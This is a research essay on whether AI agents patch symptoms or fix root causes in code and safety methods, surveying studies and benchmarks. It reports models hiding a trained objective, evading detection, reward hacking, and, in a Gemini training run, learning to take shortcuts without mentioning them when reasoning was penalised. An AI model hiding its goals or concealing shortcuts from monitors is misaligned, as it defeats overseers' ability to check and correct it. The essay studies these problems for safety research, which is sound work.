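About 16% of the faulty fixes passed every test, so the researchers found these faults only by reading the code. Passing also didn't require the model to understand the bug. In one version of the task, the models also had to write new tests, which were valid if they failed on the faulty program and passed on the developer's corrected one. Even when a model's fix passed the developers' tests, 46% to 68% of its new tests were invalid, depending on the model. The same caution applies to the motivation sections that research agents write before their experiments.

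### When the cause is on record

A regression bug breaks something that used to work, so the project's history contains the change that caused it. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) collected 200 such bugs in Java and Python for *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*. The best method they tested, a conversation with GPT-4o, repaired 39 of them when the prompt included the change that had introduced the bug, 1.6 times as many as the best result without that information. They concluded from reading the fixes that seeing the change helped the models identify the cause and avoid unnecessary edits.

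One of their examples involves a false assumption in otherwise correct code. In a library for running commands on other computers, one method escaped special characters, and a second indicated which characters the calling code still had to escape. A developer changed the first method to escape the percent sign but left the second unchanged, so the calling code escaped the percent sign again. The developers fixed this by deleting the second method's outdated check. An agent that looked only at the doubled characters might have written code to remove the extras, which would have been a patch.

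GPT-4o failed on four out of five bugs even when it was given the cause. It is now a very old model, but the cause-chain experiment described earlier gives similar evidence for a newer one, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Attempts to repair security flaws show more directly where agents go wrong. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, ran an existing repair agent called PatchAgent ten times on each bug and examined the 24 bugs that it never fixed. For nine of them, it failed to find or examine the place where the developers had made their fix. For another nine, it looked at the right line but then edited something else. For the remaining six, it edited the right line, but its changes didn't compile or didn't stop the crash. Telling the agent where to look might not have been enough for the 15 bugs in the last two groups, because it had already found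 the right line.

The researchers' own agent, Kumushi, starts from one input that crashes the program and spends up to twelve hours generating variations that also crash it. It records which functions run in each crash, adds others that a separate analysis of the code connects to the failure, and gives the model a list of the 20 most suspicious functions. An agent working this way looks for what many related failures have in common. Someone might search for the assumption behind several kinds of sycophancy in the same way.

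On 178 security flaws, Kumushi and OpenAI's coding agent Codex did about equally well on every automatic check. Human experts then compared the two agents' fixes for 144 flaws without knowing which agent had written which. They preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and rated 37 as equal. They also judged that Kumushi had produced more root-cause fixes and fewer superficial ones. The comparison comes from Kumushi's creators, but it suggests that, at least in code, experts can see a difference in depth that the automatic checks missed.

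### When the developer's fix isn't the deepest

All these comparisons use the developer's fix as the standard, which isn't always a good one. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that even developers who know a program well often fix symptoms. None of the studies of deletion or repair errors had a second group of programmers fix the same bugs, so we don't know how often a competent programmer would also have added a guard.

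Peng and colleagues describe a case in the astronomy library Astropy that shows how complicated the comparison can get. One of the library's functions checks whether an installed package is recent enough. The developers replaced a slow component for comparing version numbers with a fast one, which cut the library's loading time from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds. They also deleted code that trimmed version numbers to their numeric part, because it no longer seemed necessary. Without the trimming, the function crashed when it compared "0.12dev" with "0.12.2", and the developers restored it.

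DeepSeek V4 Pro made the same fix. GPT-5.6 and Qwen 3.8 Max went back to the slow component. Claude Opus 5 kept the fast one and switched to the slow one whenever the fast one crashed. All of these changes passed the tests. Peng and colleagues criticise the GPT, Qwen and Claude changes because they bring back a component that the developers had deliberately removed. The test took more than twice as long with GPT's version as with the developers'.

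The ranking changes if the fixes are judged by whether they remove the assumption behind the crash, which was that the fast component can compare any two version numbers. GPT and Qwen replaced the component, which removes the assumption, so they arguably made the root-cause fix. Claude added a guard. The developers' own fix also looks like a patch, since it cuts off the part of the version number that the fast component can't handle. It may still have been the best choice, because speed mattered to them. Similarity to the developers' fix therefore measures agreement with the developers, and only indirectly whether a fix addresses the root cause.

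The bug also began when somebody removed a safeguard because they couldn't see what it was for. That is a good reason for an agent to be careful about removing code in a project it has just opened.

### What human reviewers accept

Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which other people review before it becomes part of the project. Reviewers can object to a workaround that passes the tests, so their decisions might reveal patches that a benchmark misses.

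The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified without telling them who had written each change. All but 31 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

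The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. A workaround could fall under the first reason or the last, so the results don't show how many of the rejected changes were workarounds. METR also warns against comparing the agents directly with people, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers normally revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

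Rejections in real projects are even harder to interpret. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that public projects had rejected 46.4% of 3,225 bug fixes written wholly or partly by four AI agents. They read 306 of the rejected fixes and found no clear reason for about half of the rejections. Another 53 fixes had been closed after inactivity, and 18 had been replaced by another pull request. Only 17 were incorrect or incomplete according to the discussion, 21 failed automatic checks, and in eight cases the developers had chosen another approach. The study gives no rejection rate for human-written fixes.

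*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a similar mixture. Of 353 rejected pull requests, 35.7% showed a technical failure, 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons such as duplication, and the rest gave no indication of why they were rejected. A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence that agents write bad fixes, let alone shallow ones.

Reviewers can also accept a change after cutting parts of it. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) tracked 12,343 methods (named blocks of code) that agents had added in pull requests that projects later accepted. Developers deleted only 2.6% of these methods before accepting the change, but they accepted three quarters of the pull requests without any revision. In the pull requests they did revise, they deleted 9.9% of the new methods. There is no comparable figure for human-written code, and the study counts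 only code that the agent added, so it would miss old code that the agent should have removed.

The low figure may mean that the code was mostly fine, or that nobody looked very hard. Reviewers do seem to be looking less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, the number of review comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. If the same organisations use AI to write safety research code, fewer people will have a chance to notice a workaround in it.

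### Twice the output without more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that AI-written code is full of shallow fixes. It studied a software company whose technology chief had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. If many of these changes were shallow fixes, we might expect the company to be constantly undoing them, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

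This study compares the company with itself before most of its developers used AI, which provides a rough human baseline. The researchers also checked whether developers had to fix problems caused by AI-written changes. In the two weeks after such a change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but a patch could easily go undetected by both measures. A company reverses a change that does visible damage, and a guard that stops the reported failure does none. The next failure from the same cause may appear months later and somewhere else, and the developer who handles it will probably add another fix and leave the first in place. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and maintenance problems.

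Another of their findings would fit this pattern. They estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The additional fixes might be a response to faults in AI-written code, but they might equally be for old bugs that nobody previously had time to fix. The researchers had no records that could show which explanation was right.

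The share of pull requests at this company that any person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviewers took over much of the work. With fewer people reading the code, fewer would notice a bad change and ask to reverse it, so a steady reversal rate is less reassuring than it would have been in 2024.

Evidence from a much larger collection of code is less favourable. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite an analysis of 623 million code changes by the company GitClear. It found that edits that removed or updated code more than a year old fell by 74% after 2023, while constructs that hide errors became 47% more common. Widespread deletion avoidance would produce this pattern, but the data cover human and AI-written code together, and other things about software development changed in those years.

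### What a safety method lacks

A failing safety method has no developer's fix to compare against. If two agents propose different remedies for sycophancy, nobody can look up which part of the training process should have been removed. Researchers could write a reference fix, but they would first have to agree on the cause. The Astropy case shows how uncertain a reference can be even for a few lines of code that anyone can run.

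Tests are also less decisive in alignment research. A test can show whether the charting library copies an empty series or crashes. But if a model agrees with false claims in 9% of conversations, down from 12%, it may have improved, or the second set of conversations may have been easier. Developers can also usually reproduce the failure in a bug report, while a safety method may fail only in situations that nobody has thought to test.

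Researchers could adapt one idea from the software studies. Ebrahimi and colleagues' additional tests check whether a particular piece of code is still there. Similar tests could check whether a suspect component of a training process remains, for example whether ratings from people who hadn't checked the claims still influence the model. Researchers would need further experiments to determine whether that component caused the problem.

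It is unclear whether agents patch more in alignment research than in code, so the 29% from SWE-bench could be too high or too low for alignment proposals. Models have had a lot of practice at programming, with quick and reliable feedback, and they may find causes less often in a field that offers neither. However, a guard is sometimes the sensible choice in a large program, where deleting the wrong line can break something far away. An agent designing a new training method has much less existing work to protect and may be freer to start again.

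## Whether models see a flawed assumption and why they may not act on it

To make a root-cause fix, an agent has to notice that an assumption is false, judge that this flaw matters more than the method's other weaknesses, and design something that doesn't depend on the assumption. Weakness at any one step limits how often the agent succeeds. As an invented example, suppose an agent notices the false assumption in 90% of cases, gives it enough weight in 60% of those, and finds a workable redesign in half of what remains. It makes a root-cause fix 27% of the time, and perfect noticing would only raise this to 30%. Experiments on research proposals suggest that models do often notice a flaw but give it too little weight.

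### Planted flaws in research designs

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of experiment designs that differ by one flaw. They started from 981 papers that leading machine-learning conferences had picked for talks or special mention. A language model extracted the facts of an experiment, marked anything the paper left out as unspecified, and wrote the facts up as a proposal. It then planned a flaw and made a small edit to introduce it. Automatic checks discarded a pair if the edit didn't really change the experiment, if detecting the flaw required the original paper, or if odd wording gave the flaw away. A typical proposal had about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text.

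In a practice example for the study's human checkers, the edited design tunes its settings on the test set, which inflates the reported accuracy. The most common flaw, found in about a fifth of the pairs, is changing a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody could tell which one produced the result. In another 7.8%, the flaw is close to a false assumption that the design depends on, because the experiment relies on a theorem or guarantee whose conditions the edited setup no longer meets.

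Models had to choose the sounder design in each pair. They saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they chose the original both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 refused some pairs and scored 79.6% on the 1,714 it answered. Opus 4.6, an older model, scored 43%, so scores have risen quickly, and models released since may do better.

Opus 5's score of 77.9% is also closer to the ceiling than it looks. People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and the researchers estimate from their verdicts that 86% of all the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. A judge that was right on all of those and guessed on the rest would score about 90%. The researchers had also removed pairs that a panel of models solved easily, which lowers every score, so the results don't show how often a model would miss a flaw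 in ordinary research.

The flaws weren't obvious to people either. The human checkers preferred the original design in 59% of the pairs before learning which one it was. That isn't a fair human score, because their sample contained extra hard pairs and they could answer "unclear".

### Naming a flaw and choosing the design anyway

When a model was right in only one of the two orders, Ebadian and colleagues had another model compare the first model's reasoning in that order with the description of the planted flaw. Across 19 models and 8,781 such cases, the reasoning identified the exact flaw and why it mattered 85.5% of the time. Opus 4.6 was right in only one order on 871 pairs, and it explained the exact flaw on 801 of them. So on 43% of all the pairs, Opus 4.6 could explain what was wrong with the flawed design but still chose it when the order was reversed.

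This check covered only the correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the model missed the flaw the second time or saw it and excused it. The researchers also read the reasoning behind wrong answers and found that models often named the problem. In one pair, the flawed design left certain failures out of a win rate. A model called this a red flag when the two designs appeared in one order and a perfect solution when they appeared in the other. In another pair, the flawed design leaked a little information through its image captions. The model noticed the leak but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak, while the original didn't specify the procedure.

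Models often did better when they were told what to look for. On 896 harder pairs of designs, the researchers told Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design contained a deliberate flaw and asked which one. Both models improved, especially when the prompt also named the type of flaw. Prompts that asked for a separate review of each design, with the criticisms sorted by severity, also helped, particularly for Opus 4.7, even though they didn't mention a planted flaw. Some of the gain may be chance, because the researchers chose pairs that at least one of three strong models had already failed on.

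An agent repairing a failing safety method gets only some of this help. The failure shows something is wrong, but usually nobody can tell the agent what type of flaw to look for, and reviewers may not rank their criticisms.

### One proposal at a time

Comparing two nearly identical designs is easier than judging one, because the difference between them shows where the flaw is. In a second test on 1,000 pairs, models rated each design separately from 0 to 100, and Ebadian and colleagues checked whether the original got the higher rating. Opus 5 did best, with 68.8%. This score isn't directly comparable to its 77.9% on the first test, because guessing scores 50% here. The fair comparison is the share of single choices that models got right when they saw both designs, which was 86% to 88% for the strongest models. Compared with that share, every model did worse with separate ratings, by 4 to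 19 points, and better prompts didn't close the gap.

A flawed safety method usually comes without a sound version to compare it with, so the separate ratings are the more relevant test. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho and colleagues also had models judge proposals one at a time. They took 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to one machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked twelve models whether each plan was sound. Based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores, 458 of the plans were weak and 641 were strong.

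With a standard prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the weak plans and 91.8% of the strong ones. With a stricter prompt to call a plan weak unless it was clearly strong, they approved an average of 19.9% of the weak plans and 36.2% of the strong ones. Applying these averages to the whole collection gives the following numbers.

| Filter | Weak plans approved | Strong plans approved | Weak share of approvals | Strong plans rejected |
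|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 458 | 641 | 42% | 0 |
| Standard prompt | 339 | 588 | 37% | 53 |
| Strict prompt | 91 | 232 | 28% | 409 |

The standard prompt is barely better than having no filter. With the strict prompt, a smaller share of the approved plans are weak, but the models reject nearly two thirds of the strong ones. The strict prompt also doesn't seem to have made the models better at telling strong plans from weak ones. The approval rates for strong and weak plans were 18 points apart with the standard prompt and 16 points apart with the strict one, so its main effect was to make approval rarer.

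Individual models differ a great deal from these averages. With the standard prompt, only about 25% of the plans GPT-5.4 approved were weak, and it approved three quarters of the strong plans. With the strict prompt, it rejected everything. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, judged plans better with the strict prompt. 23% of the plans it approved were weak, and it approved two thirds of the strong ones. A prompt that helps one model can therefore make another reject everything, and developers would need to test each model on plans already known to be strong or weak to see how a prompt affects it.

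Even the newest of the twelve models are several releases old. The labels are also imperfect, because the reviewers had read the full papers, including results the models never saw. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked twelve researchers to judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, though, and the study didn't measure how well people do at the task.

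GPT-5.4 caught blatant flaws. When Ho and colleagues took 100 strong plans and inserted experiments that plainly couldn't test the hypothesis, the model's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was much less sensitive to subtler flaws. A false assumption in a published safety method is probably subtle, since the people who designed and reviewed the method missed it.

### Finding a cause from its symptoms

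Unlike judging a plan, diagnosis starts from failures and works back to their cause. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a test of diagnosis on a model that the company had trained to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was to score well with the reward model, a separate model that predicts raters' choices in preference training. When Anthropic gave human teams the same challenge, it showed them one of 52 behaviours that the model had learned from this training and asked for the root cause. These behaviours, which share one source, closely resemble a family of failures that follow from one false assumption.

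The auditing agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. In realistic conditions it found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was sticking with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If each run succeeded independently 13% of the time, ten runs would contain at least one correct answer in about 75% of cases, but somebody would still have to recognise it among many wrong ones.

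Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same challenge, so the figures may be somewhat too high. Planted problems may also differ from ones that arise by accident. Some failures occurred because the agent lost track of what it had done during a long investigation, not because of how it reasoned about causes.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a later benchmark with many more targets. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. Their agent could submit up to ten guesses at each model's behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right about 37% of the time. The best tools, which had another model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this above 50%.

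Better evidence didn't always improve the agent's answers. Some tools reliably produced evidence of the hidden behaviour when the researchers tested them without the agent, but the agent often used such a tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. In other cases, it saw the hidden behaviour directly and dismissed it as incidental, which is much like naming a flaw in a research design but giving it too little weight. The benchmark also covers only what a model does, and finding out why would presumably be harder.

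Obvious problems are also easier to catch in model audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent work together to examine five models. The pair identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it openly and flagged neither of the two harmless ones.

Diagnosis is routine in large cloud services, because one failing component can set off alarms in many others. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) gave six openly available models the alarms and information about how the components depend on one another. On one system, the best model had the right component and the right type of fault among its top three answers 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. On a larger system, it did so 9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing.

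The researchers catalogued 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Several would lead an agent to a patch, including blaming the component that shows the symptom, committing too early to one explanation, and keeping a claim after later evidence has contradicted it. The models also often diagnosed worse when they were given records of calls between services, apparently because they concentrated on those calls and neglected other ways a fault could spread.

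All six models were far weaker than today's best, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Their scaffolds may also have held them back. Riddell and colleagues found that a model answering in one pass was often as good at naming the fault as one that investigated step by step. The subtitle of *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), *Simple LLM Harnesses Outdiagnose Hand-Crafted Root Cause Analysis Agents*, also suggests that scaffolds can hold models back. But frontier models haven't solved the problem. They scored below 50% on a 2026 benchmark of IT work in companies by Artificial Analysis and IBM, which that paper cites.

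### Judging a design and producing one

None of these experiments required a model to repair what it had found. Ebadian and colleagues point out that a model can be better at judging work than at producing it, or the reverse, a difference researchers call the generator-discriminator gap. A model might recognise a good design that it could never have invented. It might also produce sound designs out of habit, having read thousands of them, and still fail to explain what is wrong with a bad one. A poor score on *Tampered ML* or *SoundnessBench* therefore doesn't prove that a model would write flawed proposals itself.

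An agent uses both abilities when it has to choose among its own ideas. Suppose it drafts a patch and a root-cause fix for the same failure, rates each separately, and keeps the one with the higher rating. If it were as accurate as Opus 5 was on separate ratings, it would keep the root-cause fix about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose at random. This estimate assumes that the agent thought of the root-cause fix, that a patch is as hard to recognise as a planted flaw, and that the agent judges its own work as well as other people's, which the study didn't test.

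Coding tasks offer some evidence on whether a model can act on a correct diagnosis. When Ebrahimi and colleagues showed models the exact lines to delete, four of the five almost stopped missing required deletions, with rates between 0.6% and 3.0%. But some of them then changed things they should have left alone. In about 16% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made the complete deletion but damaged or altered something else, whether or not it was shown the exact lines. Redesigning a safety method is much less mechanical than deleting marked lines, so knowing the false assumption may help less.

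### Rewards for passing tests

Part of a coding model's training rewards changes that pass tests. If the tests can't distinguish a change that adds a guard from one that removes code, this training rewards both. The tests often failed to make this distinction in Ebrahimi and colleagues' deletion-heavy tasks, where a third of the changes that passed had kept the code that the developers removed. On this explanation, models patch because training has rewarded patches.

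On the deletion benchmark, newer models left less old code in place, at least among those from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 left behind code it was supposed to remove in 114 of the 200 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 20. (Edits that removed everything required but went wrong elsewhere rose from 14 to 32.) This trend is the opposite of one prediction, that models should leave more old code in place as developers train them harder on tests. But OpenAI changed much else between these models, so general improvement could be hiding a harmful effect of test-based rewards.

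Another prediction is that training on deletions would reduce the problem, and it did in the researchers' pilot. After a small model trained on deletion examples, it left in code it was required to delete in 66.5% of tasks, down from 80.4%. Because the pilot used examples rather than rewards, it shows that training can change the habit, but not where it came from.

Scores can also influence agents while they work. The clearest sign of this in alignment research is that agents scored on a single benchmark produced narrow methods. But the agents in the shadow evaluations kept their flawed designs with no benchmark to satisfy, so a score may encourage patching but doesn't seem to be necessary for it.

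### Taking the request as given

Asking for an improved version of a method implies that the method is worth keeping. A model that accepts this premise will look for changes within the method and never question its underlying assumption. If this explanation is right, a prompt that casts doubt on the premise should make the model more likely to question that assumption.

Telling models that one of two designs contained a flaw improved their choices, but telling them to be strict about a single plan mostly made them reject more plans, sound or flawed. In code, explicitly telling models to delete the problem rather than work around it had almost no effect. However, the original request had already asked for a deletion, so the added instruction had little left to correct.

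A related idea is that preference training makes models agreeable, so they approve weak plans for the same reason they agree with false claims. If so, a base model, which hasn't had this training, should judge plans more harshly. Ho and colleagues found that the base and preference-trained versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved similarly with the standard prompt. They compared versions of only one model, but the result suggests that optimism about research plans can be present before a model is trained to be helpful.

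The prompts in these studies asked models for a verdict rather than a repair. A direct test would give models the same failing method and list of failures, then ask half to improve the method and the other half to decide whether to keep its basic idea before proposing a fix. If the second group proposed many more root-cause fixes, acceptance of the premise would be a large part of the problem and easy to address.

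### Following the literature

Language models learn what research looks like from published papers. If most papers on a failure try to fix it by adding a component to a standard method, a model may imitate them and propose another component. If this explanation is right, models will favour conventional designs even when those designs cause the flaw.

In one example from *Tampered ML*, a model defended a flawed design because it matched common practice in its field, and criticised the sound original as less standard and needlessly difficult. Ebadian and colleagues call this "convention as validity" and list it as one of seven recurring mistakes, but they don't say how often each occurs. The Anthropic agents converged on the most widely published technique for each alignment failure, which also fits this pattern, but that technique may simply have been a good place to start.

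Giving a model related papers doesn't stop it from overrating research plans. Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, an existing system that looks up related papers before it rates a research idea. At its lower thresholds it approved nearly every plan, and even at a demanding threshold it approved 65.7% of the weak ones. Models may treat resemblance to published work as a sign of quality, or the system may have found relevant papers but failed to use them well.

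A stronger test would use a failure that is usually patched but also has a less popular root-cause fix. Researchers would give models reading lists with different proportions of papers on the two remedies. If the models copy the literature, they should propose patches more often when more of the papers on their list do.

### Time, effort and permitted changes

Sometimes an agent patches because it isn't allowed to do anything else, as when Chen and colleagues' agents couldn't collect new ratings. In such cases, we can't tell from the patch whether the agent could have found or repaired the cause.

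A lack of time or effort could have the same effect as an outright ban. More reasoning helps models notice and weigh flaws. On 1,000 pairs from *Tampered ML*, every model with an adjustable level of effort became more accurate as it wrote more before answering, though the gains shrank at higher levels. Using a better model helped more. Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most other models at their best.

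Time and money seem to matter less for whole research projects, since the agents in the shadow evaluations left much of both unused. The evidence therefore suggests that effort plays a modest role in judging a design, and it gives little reason to think that more time alone would lead agents to make root-cause fixes.

### A preference for adding

People have a related habit. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams et al., 2021) reports eight experiments in which people tended to look for things to add and missed better solutions that removed something. They missed these solutions more often when nothing in the task reminded them that they could remove things, when they had only one chance to notice that adding worked badly, and when they also had to concentrate on something else.

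In one of the experiments, a Lego roof rested on a single unsteady block. Participants had to stabilise it, and each added piece cost 10 cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the block so that the roof sat on the wide pillar below. According to Science News Explores' *Most people will add something*, 40 of 98 people did this, as did 60 of 99 others who had also heard that removing pieces was free. A guard in a program is a bit like a second block added to support the roof when it would be better to remove the first.

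Models could have picked up the same preference from human writing. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) tested several models on small puzzles that have one solution by adding and another by removing. Asked to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always answered "abba" rather than "bb". Asked to make a five-brick tower and a four-brick tower the same height, it always added a brick, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76% of its valid answers. But Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick in 98% of its answers. The preference evidently isn't universal among models, and it may depend heavily on how a task is worded.

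These puzzles are also weaker tests than the human experiments. "Abba" is as good an answer as "bb", so a model that always adds has made no mistake. By contrast, Adams and colleagues showed that people overlook removal when it is the better choice. The models tested are also more than two years old, and puzzles about balancing towers have little to do with alignment.

Deletion avoidance in code is better evidence, because removal was the actual task there. Even so, a preference for adding can't be the whole explanation. Most of the models nearly always made the deletion once they knew exactly which lines to remove, and some of the strongest failed mainly by deleting too much. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention a broader tendency of coding agents to act when they should leave things alone, which would cover both errors.

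In alignment proposals, the preference would matter mainly when the best fix is to stop relying on something, such as ratings from people who can't check the answers. It would do less harm when the root-cause fix is an addition, such as giving the raters sources and time.

### Sticking with the first idea

Models have committed early to one explanation in nearly every setting where researchers have watched them reason about causes. Anthropic's auditing agents fixated on their first hypotheses, and Riddell and colleagues list this among 16 reasoning failures. Early commitment is also one of two possible reasons the agents in the shadow evaluations rarely reconsidered their designs.

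In *Tampered ML*, when a model judged a pair of designs correctly in only one order, the original design often came first in that order. Even when models were right in both orders, several reasoned longer and were less confident after reading the flawed version first. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed design changes how a model judges the sound one. This may affect an agent repairing a safety method, because it always reads the flawed version first.

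If early commitment is the problem, fresh starts should help. Combining many audits did raise the success rate from 13% to 42%, though some of that gain would come from having more attempts, regardless of why single runs failed. Chen and colleagues' agents began every attempt in a fresh session and still converged on the same techniques, but they also read a shared survey, a leaderboard and their own notes, which could easily have led them back to the same idea. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would show an agent only the list of failures, ask it to write down several possible causes with a prediction for each, and then reveal the existing method.

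## Whether patching is a bad way to make AI safe

If patches made AI safe enough, it would hardly matter whether research agents wrote patches or root-cause fixes. The case against patching has four premises. First, a patch leaves the cause of a failure active. Second, a capable system that searches for ways to score well will then find a harmful behaviour the patch doesn't cover. Third, researchers judge the repair by proxies, which can improve while the danger remains. Fourth, a mistake may become visible only after deployment, possibly too late to correct. The first premise is partly true by definition, but experiments are needed to find out whether that cause leads to harm elsewhere.

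### The nearest strategy that nobody has blocked

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the second premise in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. He imagines an AI with a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number, and the AI picks the best option it can think of. When people dislike the option it picks, they add a penalty P:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

Blocking an option with a penalty works until the AI can think of more options. It then picks the highest-scoring option that doesn't trigger the penalty. That option will probably resemble the blocked one, because whatever made the blocked one score well tends to make similar options score well too.

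In Yudkowsky's story, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and the programmers add a 100-point penalty for doing so. The AI turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug the penalties don't cover, then to paying people to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign for heroin. The programmers penalize each plan, and the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish. This seems to work until the AI is too capable for anyone to edit, and it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

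The penalties achieve so little because the AI can switch to an option it values almost as much. In a hypothetical example, the AI values heroin at 100 points, cocaine at 98 and jokes at 10. When the first penalty cuts heroin to 0, the AI loses only two points by switching to cocaine, so it has no reason to go back to jokes.

The argument against patching depends on three conditions. First, the AI must be searching for anything that satisfies some criterion. Second, it must have too many alternatives for people to list. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares serves the same purpose. Third, people must be unable to state exactly what they want. A chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches, because the rules define winning completely.

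One commenter on the page agreed with the logic but doubted that anyone would build such a system, since maximising something minus a few improvised penalties "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky replied that the alternative designs would probably turn out to maximise something too. Today's language models only partly fit his description. Developers reward them for finishing tasks and penalise some of the ways they do so, but nobody writes the models' goals as a utility function.

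### A penalty for getting caught

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training of this kind. The agent earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. In the simplest version, a violation pays whenever

extra reward from the violation > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose that an agent gets 1 point for completing a task and loses 2 points if it is caught breaking the rules. It succeeds 40% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time by breaking them. Breaking the rules therefore adds 0.5 points to its average score before penalties, so it scores higher by breaking them if the monitor catches fewer than a quarter of violations. If the monitor catches half, the agent does better by obeying, averaging 0.4 points instead of −0.1. But if further training teaches the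 agent to avoid detection, and the monitor catches only a tenth of violations, breaking the rules averages 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 for obeying.

Baum argues that under such rewards, more training can make an agent less safe. A better monitor helps but leaves the incentive in place. Separate alignment training may not help much, because an agent that can tell it apart from task training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. This analysis of incentives shows what behaviour training can favour, but not how often real training produces it.

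Google accidentally measured something similar in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

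If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have seen a modest improvement.

This is a good measured case of a cause that stays active after a symptom disappears. The penalty taught the model to write less about shortcuts but left in place whatever rewarded taking them. However, the comparison with the other run covers only mentions of shortcuts, so the rise in shortcuts themselves may have had another cause. Nobody had chosen this penalty as a remedy, and one that reliably applied to the shortcuts themselves might have worked better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives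 the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Whether a model can learn the missing patches

Yudkowsky's programmers lose because each penalty covers little beyond the cases it describes. They would do much better if the AI could work out the remaining penalties for itself. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could do this given enough examples, for instance by inferring a rule against imprisoning small children from very different restrictions. The post also warns that the AI might simply learn to manipulate the people who supply the examples. A commenter gives a real example of failure to generalise. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and when the rules changed to exclude a strategy, it several times found a similar one.

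Language models have a large advantage over Eurisko, because they were trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI which had absorbed all of human values would need only one instruction, to avoid solutions of low value. But Baum points out that a model can show a good understanding of a safety rule when asked about it and still fail to apply it during a task.

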